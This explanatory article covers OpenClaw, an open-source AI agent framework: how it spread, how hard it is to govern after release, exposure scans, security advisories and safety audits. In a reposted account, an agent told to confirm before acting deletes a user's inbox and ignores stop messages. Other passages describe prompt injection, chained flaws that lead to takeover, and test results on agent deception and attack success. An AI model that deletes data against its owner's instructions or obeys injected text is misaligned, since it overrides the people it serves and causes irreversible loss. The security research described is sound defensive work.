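# Viral open-source AI agents: what governance can still do after release

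## What does it mean to govern an open-source agent after its release?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can run commands, read and write files, and use a person's online accounts. To do this, the model needs an agent framework (also called a harness), which is software that connects it to tools, files, accounts and memory. Some frameworks belong to companies, which run them on their own servers. Others are open-source, meaning that their licence lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute the code.

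The best-known open-source agent framework is OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Early in 2026, it spread to hundreds of thousands of hobbyists within weeks. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes them sending email, managing calendars and checking in for flights, all by writing to the agent in a chat app. A non-profit foundation now looks after the code.

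Governing an open-source agent means steering how people use it. A state can do this, for example through its courts, but volunteers who maintain the code, companies that sell access to a model, and websites that block automated visitors can also help. Before release, they can all deal with the developer, who decides what the software does by default and whether to publish it. After release, the software is on many private machines, and anyone who wants to change how it is used has to look for something those machines still have in common.

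### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has installed OpenClaw on a spare computer at home. The agent is self-hosted, meaning it runs on hardware the user controls. From a phone, the user sends it the message "clear my inbox". *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the parts that handle the message, and the *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's manual gives the order of events.

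The message goes through a chat service, such as Telegram, to a piece of OpenClaw code that checks whether the sender is on a list of permitted people. It then goes to the gateway, the program that connects all the other parts. The gateway queues the message and passes it to the agent runtime, which prepares the text the model will read. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, that text combines standing instructions, a short list of the available skills, some background files and the settings for this run. The model has no access to the user's history unless the runtime includes it in the text.

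A skill is a downloadable package of instructions or code that teaches an agent a task. Users install skills from an online catalogue called a registry. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub. One skill there, Jay's *Gmail*, lets the agent search, draft, archive and trash mail, and it requires permission to access the full mailbox.

The runtime sends the prepared text to a model company through its API, a paid interface for sending requests to a model on the company's servers. The model may respond with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its settings, such as a search for newsletters older than a month. The model has no direct access to the mailbox, so OpenClaw checks that the tool call has the right form and executes it, using an access token that the user granted during set-up. Google's servers accept the token and return a list of messages. The runtime adds the list to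 the text and calls the model again, and the model may now respond with a tool call that moves those messages to the trash. The loop repeats until the model produces a final reply, which goes back to the phone.

An owner can also lose control of a running agent. Willison (2026) reposted the account of a user who had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it quickly delete the user's inbox. Messages from the user's phone did not stop it, so the user had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent.

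### Six dependencies, six possible control points

That one errand relied on six things, and different people hold them.

| What the agent depends on | In the inbox example | Who can change or withdraw it | What the user can switch to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | OpenClaw | The maintainers, for new versions only | An older copy, or another framework |
| Model | A hosted model such as Claude or GPT | The company that runs it | A rival's model, or one on the user's own hardware |
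| Skill | The Gmail skill | Its author and the registry | Another skill, or a home-made one |
| Host machine | A spare computer | The user, or a hosting firm if the user rents a server | Almost any computer |
| Credentials | The access token for the mailbox | Google and the user | Another kind of login |
| Services | Telegram and Gmail | The firms that run them | Another chat app easily, another mailbox with trouble |

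Each row is a possible control point, meaning a person, firm or service that many users depend on and through which someone can still influence what the agents do. The amount of influence varies considerably between rows because OpenClaw's design makes some parts easy to replace.

The model is the clearest case. Suwansathit and colleagues note that a user can swap models without changing the rest of the runtime, and that the runtime already tries alternatives when a request fails. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qianwen models among the choices, and availability among the reasons for picking one. If a company cuts off an agent, the user may therefore just switch to a competitor's model. The user may also switch to an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download,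 and then no company controls the agent's access to the model.

Restricting skills is hardly more of an obstacle, because an agent can find tools itself. When Scientific American's reporter forwarded some voice memos for transcription, the agent found suitable software online, installed it and transcribed them. Deleting a dangerous package from a registry is worth doing because it protects the people who would have installed it, but the agents keep the underlying ability. The framework has substitutes too. Hermes Agent, a rival, offers the same Gmail functions. Its manual page, Nous Research's *Google Workspace*, tells each user to register a Google Cloud project and create their own credentials, so Google faces many one-person applications rather than a single Hermes application it could switch off.

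OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists the chat logins, keys for model companies, access tokens, and transcripts of past sessions stored on the user's disk. The maintainers do not hold any of these and cannot withdraw them, but the firm that issued a token can revoke it wherever it is stored. The mailbox a token gives access to is also the hardest part of the chain to replace. A user can change the model by editing a setting, whereas leaving Gmail means telling every correspondent and updating every online account with a new address.

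### Why nobody can take the code back

The publisher of open-source software cannot change it overnight for every user, as a firm can with an AI service that runs on its own servers. A car maker cannot do that either, but it knows roughly who its buyers are and can write to them. The open-source publisher does not know even roughly who its users are, so it cannot contact them that way.

OpenClaw carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, alter and pass on the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The maintainers could release future versions under stricter terms, but existing copies would keep the old ones. On GitHub, where the project is hosted, a fork is an independent copy that its owner can change and publish. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 16,578 forks of OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, about nine weeks after the repository opened, and OpenClaw's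 GitHub page showed 73,120 on 17 April. Most of these forks are probably idle, and the count leaves out everyone who simply downloaded the program. Neither fact matters much to whether the software can be recalled, because a single intact copy is enough to restart the project.

There is also no customer list. According to OpenClaw's home page, an installation by default sends the foundation only a daily check for new versions, which the user can turn off. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each gateway, and in a home installation that operator is the user. A regulator has no administrator above the user to send an order to.

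Before release, a developer can leave out a risky function, set safer defaults or keep the code private, and that decision applies to every later user. After release, the developer can offer an improved version and hope that people install it. Everyone else has to act on the model, skills, machine, credentials or services the agent uses, and can at most make some uses slower, more expensive or riskier for the person running the agent.

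### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The standard statement of why late control is difficult comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the two conditions he began from, which are that people must know what harm a technology does or will do, and that they must still be able to change the technology to prevent it. The two seldom hold at once. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) reproduces the passage in which he wrote that early on "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and that by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the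 air pollution. The pollution is now easy to measure, but the car is very hard to change.

Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless, but advised people to favour decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, and to be wary of technologies that resist correction. Genus and Stirling list his warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle.

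OpenClaw has none of those features. It is small and free, and it runs on an ordinary computer. By Collingridge's signs it should be easy to correct, and it is for any one user, who can uninstall it. But in his cases, large organisations could reverse course, at great expense. A released agent has no such owner, and its low cost, which on his account should keep options open, also lets anyone set up another copy.

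The other half of the dilemma, early ignorance, fits OpenClaw less well than it fits the car. Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a motor car in 1908. Some of OpenClaw's dangers were also foreseeable. Security researchers had for years described prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads and the agent treats it as instructions. An agent with access to both a mailbox and a command line was an obvious target. It was much harder to foresee which of many hobby projects would suddenly have a mass of users. Croy also objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of the harm. Spending nothing may seem sensible for a weekend project that almost nobody uses yet.

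A second idea, the pacing problem, is that law changes more slowly than technology. In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland complains that regulations often address "a snapshot of a technology" that has already moved on. Marchant adds in his own chapter that the gap is widening because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades while technical change has sped up. In one of his examples, an American air-quality statute, Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the environmental agency to revise the standard periodically. Marchant's remedies include faster rule-making, laws that expire unless renewed, and rules that state principles instead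 of technical detail.

Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma as in a sense the same. For open-source software, it is better to separate them because they need different remedies. Before it was five months old, OpenClaw had changed its name twice and accumulated 470 security advisories, by the count of Suwansathit and colleagues. Few legislatures can pass anything in that time. But even if a legislature could act overnight, the program would already be on private machines all over the world, so faster lawmaking helps only if there is someone the law can be enforced against.

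### Governing through intermediaries

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu answered a similar worry in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), about a network that enthusiasts had expected to escape national law because it had no borders. Movius (2007), in *Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, Who Controls the Internet?*, summarises the book's main argument as being that governments still regulate the internet by coercing and controlling local intermediaries. France, for instance, forced Yahoo to restrict the sale of Nazi memorabilia. It could put pressure on Yahoo, which had business to lose in France, without having to find each buyer and seller who used the site. Goldsmith and Wu describe the result as "a bordered network where territorial law, government power, and international relations matter", as quoted in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*.

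Some people will always get around control that relies on an intermediary, but it can still succeed if most people don't bother. Governments also look for ways around intermediaries. *Infrastructural power*, a study of "points of control" in the internet, includes among their strategies building new routes around a node and creating smaller local ones. A hobbyist who moves from a company's API to an open-weight model at home is doing much the same thing on a very small scale. The argument for control through intermediaries therefore applies well to a self-hosted agent's mailbox, less well to its model, and hardly at all to the code on the user's own disk.

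### Four tests for a lever

A lever here is any means by which someone can still change how people use released software. The four questions used to compare levers were devised for this reference, not taken from the works above.

1. How many users depend on the control point? Gmail holds the mail of a very large number of people, while any one Gmail skill has only the users who chose to install it.
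2. How easily can they replace it? A substitute that takes two minutes to set up leaves a lever with little force, except over people who do not know about it or do not care to look.
3. How fast does it work? A cancelled token can stop an agent at its next request. A statute may take years, and an agent can empty a mailbox in minutes.
4. What lawful use does it break? If Google closed Gmail to all outside software, agents would lose their usual way in, and so would ordinary mail programs and backup tools.

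High scores on all four are rare, because the services people cannot easily leave are mostly the ones that carry the most lawful traffic. Google could block agents from Gmail far more thoroughly than ClawHub could by deleting a skill, but the disruption would mostly affect people who have never run an agent.

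## How do agent projects spread so fast?

OpenClaw set off the second craze for open-source agent frameworks. The first, in spring 2023, centred on AutoGPT and BabyAGI and faded within months. AutoGPT ran much the same loop as OpenClaw does, so OpenClaw probably fared differently mostly because the circumstances around them had changed.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly, running web searches or saving files along the way. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published BabyAGI at about the same time. This short script kept a to-do list, and the model wrote an answer to the top task, proposed new tasks and reordered the list. The original version had no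 tools, so it could write about a task but not act on it.

AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub and passed 100,000 stars within weeks. A star is a public bookmark that any GitHub user can add with one click. People used AutoGPT to compare headphones, outline podcasts and invent recipes. One user told a copy named ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted disparaging remarks about people on Twitter, which brought the project a lot of press.

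But AutoGPT usually failed to finish its tasks. GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent lost track of earlier steps and repeated them. When a Wired reporter asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. GPT-4 cost at least three cents per 1,000 tokens sent (about 750 words) and six cents per 1,000 received. A run of fifty steps that each sent 4,000 tokens and received 500 therefore cost $7.50, even if it achieved nothing. Richards's company raised $12 million that October and kept developing the software, but public interest had faded by then.

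No regulator seems to have acted against either project. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the same weeks, but ChatGPT was run by a company that could receive the order. Nobody found out whether an authority could have stopped AutoGPT, because AutoGPT did not work well enough to make the question urgent.

### OpenClaw's first year

Steinberger put the first code online in late November 2025 as Warelay. In early January the project took the name Clawdbot, under which it became famous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then made a trademark complaint, which led to another name change but did not slow the project's growth. Willison noted that by mid-February the project had 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code) from 600 contributors. By May it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

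| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Steinberger publishes the code as Warelay |
| 27–30 January 2026 | Clawdbot becomes Moltbot, then OpenClaw |
| Mid-February | Steinberger announces a move to OpenAI; the project has 196,000 stars |
| 2 March | 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks |
| Late March | About 325,000 stars |
| May | More than 360,000 stars |
| Early July | The OpenClaw Foundation introduces itself |
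| 30 August | The foundation releases version 2.0 |

Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's support. OpenClaw's announcement describes the foundation as an American non-profit with its own paid staff, which exists partly to keep the code under the MIT licence. OpenAI is a major donor, but the University of Michigan is the largest. Some accounts nonetheless treat OpenClaw as OpenAI's property because OpenAI hired Steinberger. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes the foundation as one that OpenAI set up.

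So OpenAI does not own OpenClaw but has a good deal of influence over it. According to the same announcement, Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements shared with OpenClaw.

### What carried it

Steinberger did not need anyone's permission to publish. GitHub puts a project online as soon as its author uploads it, without the review that Apple requires before a phone app enters its store. No model company had to approve the launch either, because users supplied their own API keys or subscriptions.

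The models were also much better than in 2023. *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* explains that agents became practical as models learned to plan over several steps, reflect on their earlier output and use outside tools. In 2025, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had already won over many programmers. Anyone could buy this ability by the request, so Steinberger did not have to build it, and one person's weekend project could do what AutoGPT could not. A new model can also improve every framework that connects to it without the maintainers releasing anything, so a framework that is too clumsy to worry about one year may be capable the next.

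Price also mattered. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website, attributes much of the boom to flat-rate subscriptions. Anthropic's Claude Max plan cost $200 a month, and the history cites analysts' rough estimate that the same heavy use through the API would have cost more than five times as much. AutoGPT's users paid for every failed step, while subscribers had more reason to experiment because they could keep trying at no extra charge, up to the plan's limits, and post a video of an attempt that worked.

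Those videos were easy to follow because the user only had to send a message. The United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine* points out that earlier frameworks required people to write code, while OpenClaw took instructions over WhatsApp. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January, drew more spectators. By February a company called AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, was promoting an easy-to-use version of OpenClaw with a Super Bowl advertisement. Willison found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name.

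The chat app made OpenClaw easy to use, but installing it still took some skill with a command line. Other people soon made a business of installing it for users. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people in China queuing outside Tencent's headquarters on a Friday in March so that its engineers could put OpenClaw on their laptops. Independent engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) for a visit. Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu also embraced OpenClaw or a spin-off through their cloud businesses. The software was free, but an agent needs a model and often a rented server, and the cloud companies sold both. Chinese developers also adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models and to domestic messaging apps.

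Local governments also offered money, even as national authorities were warning state bodies against the software. Shenzhen's Longgang district offered up to 10 million yuan to one-person companies, and Wuxi up to 5 million for OpenClaw-powered advances in robotics and industry. Nobody at OpenClaw had to organise or pay for any of this. Local firms took the code themselves, whereas a company that wanted the same reach would have needed partners in each country, whom a regulator could have questioned.

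Developers and companies also built on the idea behind OpenClaw. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) surveys similar projects in several programming languages. NanoClaw, an alternative, runs agents in containers, which isolate them from the rest of the machine, and ZeroClaw is written in a different language, Rust. Moonshot, a Chinese model company, runs Kimi Claw on its own servers, so its customers install nothing. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw and open-weight models with a single command.

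Anyone who forks OpenClaw must keep its copyright notice, but a developer who writes a program from scratch to do the same job has no obligations under OpenClaw's license. Skills written for OpenClaw can also work in Hermes Agent, which uses the same file format. Even if someone had removed OpenClaw from the internet in April, many substitutes would have remained, some run by large companies and others by individual hobbyists.

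### What the numbers count

A GitHub star shows that someone once liked the look of a project, not that they installed it. People seldom remove their stars when they lose interest, so the total keeps rising after use has dropped. The Linux Foundation also cautions on its dashboard for open-source projects that star and fork counts can be artificially inflated.

*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, argues that stars track how accessible a project is and how readily it goes viral, but are a poor measure of whether businesses trust it. In April it found more than 180 start-ups around OpenClaw with combined revenue of about $320,000 a month, an average of under $1,800 each, and no customers among the Fortune 500. The lack of Fortune 500 customers is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a free program has no customers in the usual sense, and Microsoft has since built its Scout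 agents on OpenClaw's code. But the revenue is tiny for a project with more than 360,000 stars.

Estimates of active users made within a few weeks of each other differ about tenfold, which suggests that nobody outside the project knew the true number. *Governance by Design* (2026) gives more than 2 million a month as of March, inferred from GitHub traffic and package downloads. *ASTELD* gives more than 3 million in April, and *China's OpenClaw craze* (Fang, 2026) gives 20 million.

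Download counts are more reliable, but they include updates as well as new installations. Snyk, a security company, recorded about 1.6 million downloads of OpenClaw in a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, when the project had about 354,000 stars. Huxiu counted 106 stable versions in 230 days, or about three a week. If every installation had downloaded every version, 1.6 million weekly downloads would represent only about half a million installations. This estimate is rough because many users skip updates and automated systems download packages that no person ever opens.

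Amplifying, which tracks the use of AI coding tools, shows that download counts can differ widely from real use. Daily downloads of one package rose at least thirtyfold for a week in spring 2026 and then immediately fell back, which Amplifying attributes to automated traffic. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude Code roughly halved in late April because the company had started recommending a different installer.

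*ASTELD* also cites about 500,000 instances that were visible from the internet in late March. A scan like this at least finds software that is running, but it misses agents behind home routers and includes forgotten test servers.

The foundation could provide the best count of running copies from its daily version checks. In its July announcement, it instead reported "4.5 million new claws being born every week", without defining a claw. If each claw were a new user, OpenClaw would have gained more people every week than *ASTELD*'s estimate of its whole monthly audience in April. The figure presumably counts something smaller, perhaps each new agent or session.

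Another measure is how many tokens agents use. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, publishes daily totals. Robo Rhythms' *Hermes Agent Just Took OpenClaw’s OpenRouter Top Spot* reports that Hermes Agent used 224 billion tokens on 10 May and OpenClaw used 186 billion. Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* gives the figures for 26 May as 629 billion and 154 billion. Hermes's volume had nearly tripled while OpenClaw's had fallen by about a sixth, so users who switched from OpenClaw can explain only a small part of Hermes's growth, unless they used far more tokens after switching. Some may have, since there are complaints that Hermes uses more tokens for the same work. Smith adds that the ranking covers only apps that choose to take part. It also leaves out anyone who buys directly from a model company or runs a model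 at home.

### After the peak

Public curiosity faded first. Google's index of search interest in OpenClaw climbed in January, peaked in March, plunged in April and was close to zero by July, according to 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The index is relative to its own peak, and people who already run an agent have little reason to search for it, so it exaggerates the fall in use. It is also a poor guide to China, where few people use Google.

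The rate of new stars also fell. Huxiu puts it at 5,900 a day in February and March and about 800 a week in late August, when Hermes Agent was gaining nearly 9,000 a week. The February and March figure looks high, because the dated totals for the second half of February work out at around 3,400 a day. Even from that lower rate, the drop was about 97%.

Developers kept working on OpenClaw's code after other activity on the project had peaked. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examines the project's history and repeated snapshots of ClawHub. Bug reports, proposed changes and the creation of new skills all peaked in March, but commits kept climbing, from 2,151 in December to 16,832 in May, before falling to 7,124 in June. According to Huxiu, 933 people then contributed to version 2.0, 569 of them for the first time. The project was still publishing releases in October, including *v2026.10.1*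 (OpenClaw, 2026).

Activity on GitHub is also no longer good evidence of human interest. Steinberger complains in Huxiu's article of contributors whose AI tools submit hundreds of proposed changes at a time.

Most of the skills remained after public interest faded. Xiong and Zhang found 65,175 in the registry in June, nearly double the number 91 days earlier, and 97.5% of them were still there three weeks later. The registry was still growing by then, though more slowly, by about 130 skills a day compared with about 350 over the spring. Anyone who has to police it must deal with the skills left from the boom, with much less public attention than there was at the time.

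Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reports that people who left found the software difficult and the tokens expensive, and that the United States now has more OpenClaw instances than China. Costs had jumped for many users in April, when Anthropic stopped letting its subscriptions cover OpenClaw. By then, some rivals were easier to install, and OpenAI and Anthropic were adding similar functions to their own products. Many people who left OpenClaw could switch to an agent that worked better, unlike those who had left AutoGPT because agents did not work at the time.

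The Taipei Times (2026) reported that by early April, the people who had earned money installing OpenClaw in China were charging to remove it and recover files it had deleted. Nobody has counted the owners who have left it installed but don't use it. A forgotten copy can keep running on the last version it installed, with access to its owner's accounts.

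## What went wrong with OpenClaw, and how well is it measured?

Outsiders can find some of the copies that owners have forgotten. OpenClaw's control panel opens in a web browser, and companies that scan the internet can detect panels that are reachable online. Security companies began counting these panels in the last week of January 2026. Their counts are the largest body of data on OpenClaw's risks, but each count depends heavily on what the company searched for.

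### What the scans counted

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives an early count of OpenClaw copies. Censys, which scans the internet continuously, searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The number of matches rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, ending on 31 January. By then the project had changed its name to OpenClaw, so the search would have missed copies that already showed the new name.

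On 9 February, SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, published its own count in *Beyond the Hype*. A search by page title found 24,034 instances, and a search for the project's icon raised the total to 40,214. These were at 28,663 internet addresses, since one address can host several instances. Three days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported more than 135,000 instances, far above counts from earlier the same day. Some of that increase was probably real growth, but SecurityScorecard's revised post gives only 42,900 addresses, so the firm may also have been counting more instances at each address.

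The security blog CyberDesserts got the figure of 63,070 for 31 March by querying Censys's data, as its *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) explains. Censys did not publish the figure itself. The query counted machines that Censys had labelled as running OpenClaw and had checked within the past day or so. CyberDesserts compares the result with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53% in six weeks, but this is shaky because the two numbers come from different companies. The two Censys figures show a near tripling between January and March, but they come from different queries and are not a reliable trend either.

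The estimate of 500,000 that *ASTELD* cites has a weaker basis. Claw Times traces a figure of that size to an interview at a security conference, where Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up the number on Censys and read out "almost half a million". CyberDesserts got about an eighth of that from the same search engine at almost the same time, most likely because Maor used a much broader query.

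| Date in 2026 | Count | Who counted | What they searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 instances | Censys | Two page titles with the project's old names |
| 9 February | 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard | The project's icon, after a search by page title |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 instances | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu's report | Probably the same features |
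| Late March | Almost 500,000 instances | Maor, in Claw Times' account | Unknown |
| 31 March | 63,070 instances | CyberDesserts | Censys's own label for OpenClaw, on four network ports |

### Exposure and takeover

Most of the control panels Censys reached still asked for a token, which works like a password, so strangers who could see a panel could not necessarily use it. HKU ITS's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from a university's IT service, put the number with no login at more than 900. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, warned that a misconfigured panel could let a stranger read every credential the agent used and months of private messages (Krebs on Security, 2026).

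An attacker could still take over an instance that had a login if it ran a version with a known flaw. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances on which an attacker could run programs remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) both reported this number next to a claim that 63% of deployments were vulnerable. But 12,812 is 32% of the 40,214 instances, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. It would be 63% of about 20,300, a total that SecurityScorecard did not publish.

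One other pair of numbers in the firm's post comes close to the percentage. The firm found 18,328 panels that still had one of the project's old names, and dividing that by the 28,663 addresses gives 63.9%. The percentage may have come from this division, though that is a guess. If so, it is a rough share of outdated copies, not all of which were open to takeover. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a check of the firm's claims against OpenClaw's code, rates the percentage as unverifiable. The revised post replaces it with 35.4%, which does have a denominator (15,200 instances out of 42,900 addresses).

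SecurityScorecard also linked some instances to earlier break-ins and to hacking groups that work for governments. A link to a break-in means that the organisation hosting the instance appears in records of past breaches, which may have nothing to do with OpenClaw. The firm first reported 549 instances with such a link, then raised the figure to 53,300 in a revised post. Because so many instances run on a few large cloud services, one old breach at a hosting company could account for many of these links. A link to a hacking group means that someone had previously seen the group use the same address or hosting service. SecurityScorecard calls this "an intelligence signal, not proof of direct operation".

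The scans also miss some of the risk. According to SecurityScorecard, one of the January flaws let an attacker take over even a copy that wasn't visible from the internet if its owner opened a malicious link. CyberDesserts adds that closing the port removes a copy from the count but doesn't change the agent's permissions.

### Who had installed the fixes?

OpenClaw's developers fixed three severe flaws in a version released on 29 January. The project took its present name at about the same time, so the name on a copy's control panel shows roughly whether the copy predates the fixes. Of the 23,505 panels that SecurityScorecard sorted by name, 9,280 displayed Clawdbot, 9,048 Moltbot and 5,177 OpenClaw. About 78% of these copies therefore seem to have lacked the fixes eleven days after that version came out, although attack code for all three flaws was already public.

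Most of the outdated copies can't have been online for long. Censys had counted only about 1,000 instances less than a week before 31 January, so most of the others probably went online in the two weeks or so before SecurityScorecard published its count. Their owners had been keen to try the software in its first weeks of fame but did not update it, and some may have installed an outdated version even after the fixes appeared.

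A single scan cannot show whether owners updated later. That requires following the same machines over time, as *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) does for exposed servers of Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models on the user's own hardware. The study tracks these servers past the release of five security fixes. Depending on the fix, 0.43–2.90% of the addresses with an outdated version had upgraded by mid-February, and 30–65% had disappeared from view. For each fix, between 882 and 1,796 new addresses also appeared with versions older than the fix. Some of the missing servers may have moved to another address. Even so, the number of outdated servers at the original addresses fell mainly because servers disappeared, since owners updated very few of them.

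No comparable study of OpenClaw seems to exist. If its users behave like Ollama's, a falling count of exposed copies is poor evidence that people are installing fixes.

### 470 security advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues classified the 470 OpenClaw advisories (public notices that describe a flaw and usually its fix) from 31 January to 15 April. The first wave of 73, up to 16 February, came mostly from a coordinated audit. The second wave of 150 came over twelve days, while developers were still merging fixes from the first. The remaining 247 came in March and early April, as more researchers joined in and the project got better at handling reports.

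| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects all the other parts | 121 |
| Chat connections | Receive messages from Telegram, Slack and other services | 119 |
| Command filter | Decides which commands may run | 77 |
| Tool interface | Turns the model's tool calls into actions | 69 |
| Containers | Isolate the agent from the rest of the machine | 39 |
| Skills and plug-ins | Add functions written by other people | 28 |
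| Model's input | Holds everything the model reads | 11 |
| Other parts | Include the operating system and links between agents | 6 |

The gateway and the chat connections account for just over half of the flaws. OpenClaw is supposed to obey only people on its owner's list, but in thirteen cases the code recognised them by a name that the sender could change, even though the chat service also supplied a permanent ID. Developers had written the connections to fifteen chat services separately, and several of the connections contained this same mistake. The project's automated tests for Telegram had even counted matching by username as correct behaviour, and the fix reversed the test.

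The command filter had a similar problem. It tried to identify a command from its text, but the same command can be written in many ways. Developers closed one gap after another without changing the assumption that the text was enough to identify a command.

Repairing one part at a time is also risky because an attacker can combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three, each rated moderate or high, in the gateway and in the program that runs commands on the owner's machine. Together they let an attacker get from a model's tool call to control of the computer without logging in. Each part of OpenClaw applies its own trust rules, and no single check covers the whole path. A repair in one place blocks the known combination but doesn't change what the next part accepts. Prompt injection makes this worse because it can lead the model to request something that the filter would allow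 anyway. Only 11 advisories concern the model's input, but an attack that starts there can bypass checks in parts that have far more advisories.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 advisories by 15 May, 132 more than a month earlier, and traces the repair for 472 of them. The count reflects how hard people looked for flaws as much as how dangerous the software was, since a project that nobody examines has no advisories. It also doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaws, though it does show how much an owner who never updates is missing.

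### How the agents behave in tests

An agent whose code works as intended can also do damage if its model misreads a request or obeys a stranger. Researchers test for this by giving the agent risky tasks under controlled conditions. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) used 34 such tasks. Twenty came from two existing collections of safety tests, seven came from a study of whether agents deceive the people they work for, and the researchers designed the other seven for OpenClaw. To avoid real damage, they let the agent write its intended action to a file and counted that as taking the action.

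*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the agent passed 58.9% of 34 tests covering six kinds of risk. It passed all the tests for made-up facts or tools, 57% of those for prompt injection, and none of those for handling misunderstood requests. The last group may have had only about six tests, but the result is still worrying because an agent that misunderstands a request may delete something rather than just give a useless answer, as a chatbot would.

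*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), by another team, reports that 113 of 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, succeeded (55%). In both studies the researchers chose tasks likely to expose failures, so neither percentage measures how often an agent fails in normal use. OpenClaw's users also choose which model it runs on, and the results could be quite different with another model.

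### Moltbook

The most famous story about OpenClaw's agents, that of Moltbook, was partly an illusion. Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January as a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, Moltbook accounts had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in its database, or 88 agents for each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register agents in bulk, and that the site had no way to tell an agent from a person using a script. Moltbook later began to separate the two, and in June it listed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner.

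Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which posts people had prompted. An OpenClaw agent visits Moltbook on a schedule, for example every four hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A result near zero means the posts were evenly spaced. Li treated anything below 0.5 as a sign of an agent acting by itself, and anything above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% fell into the first group and 54.8% into the second, with the rest unclear. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

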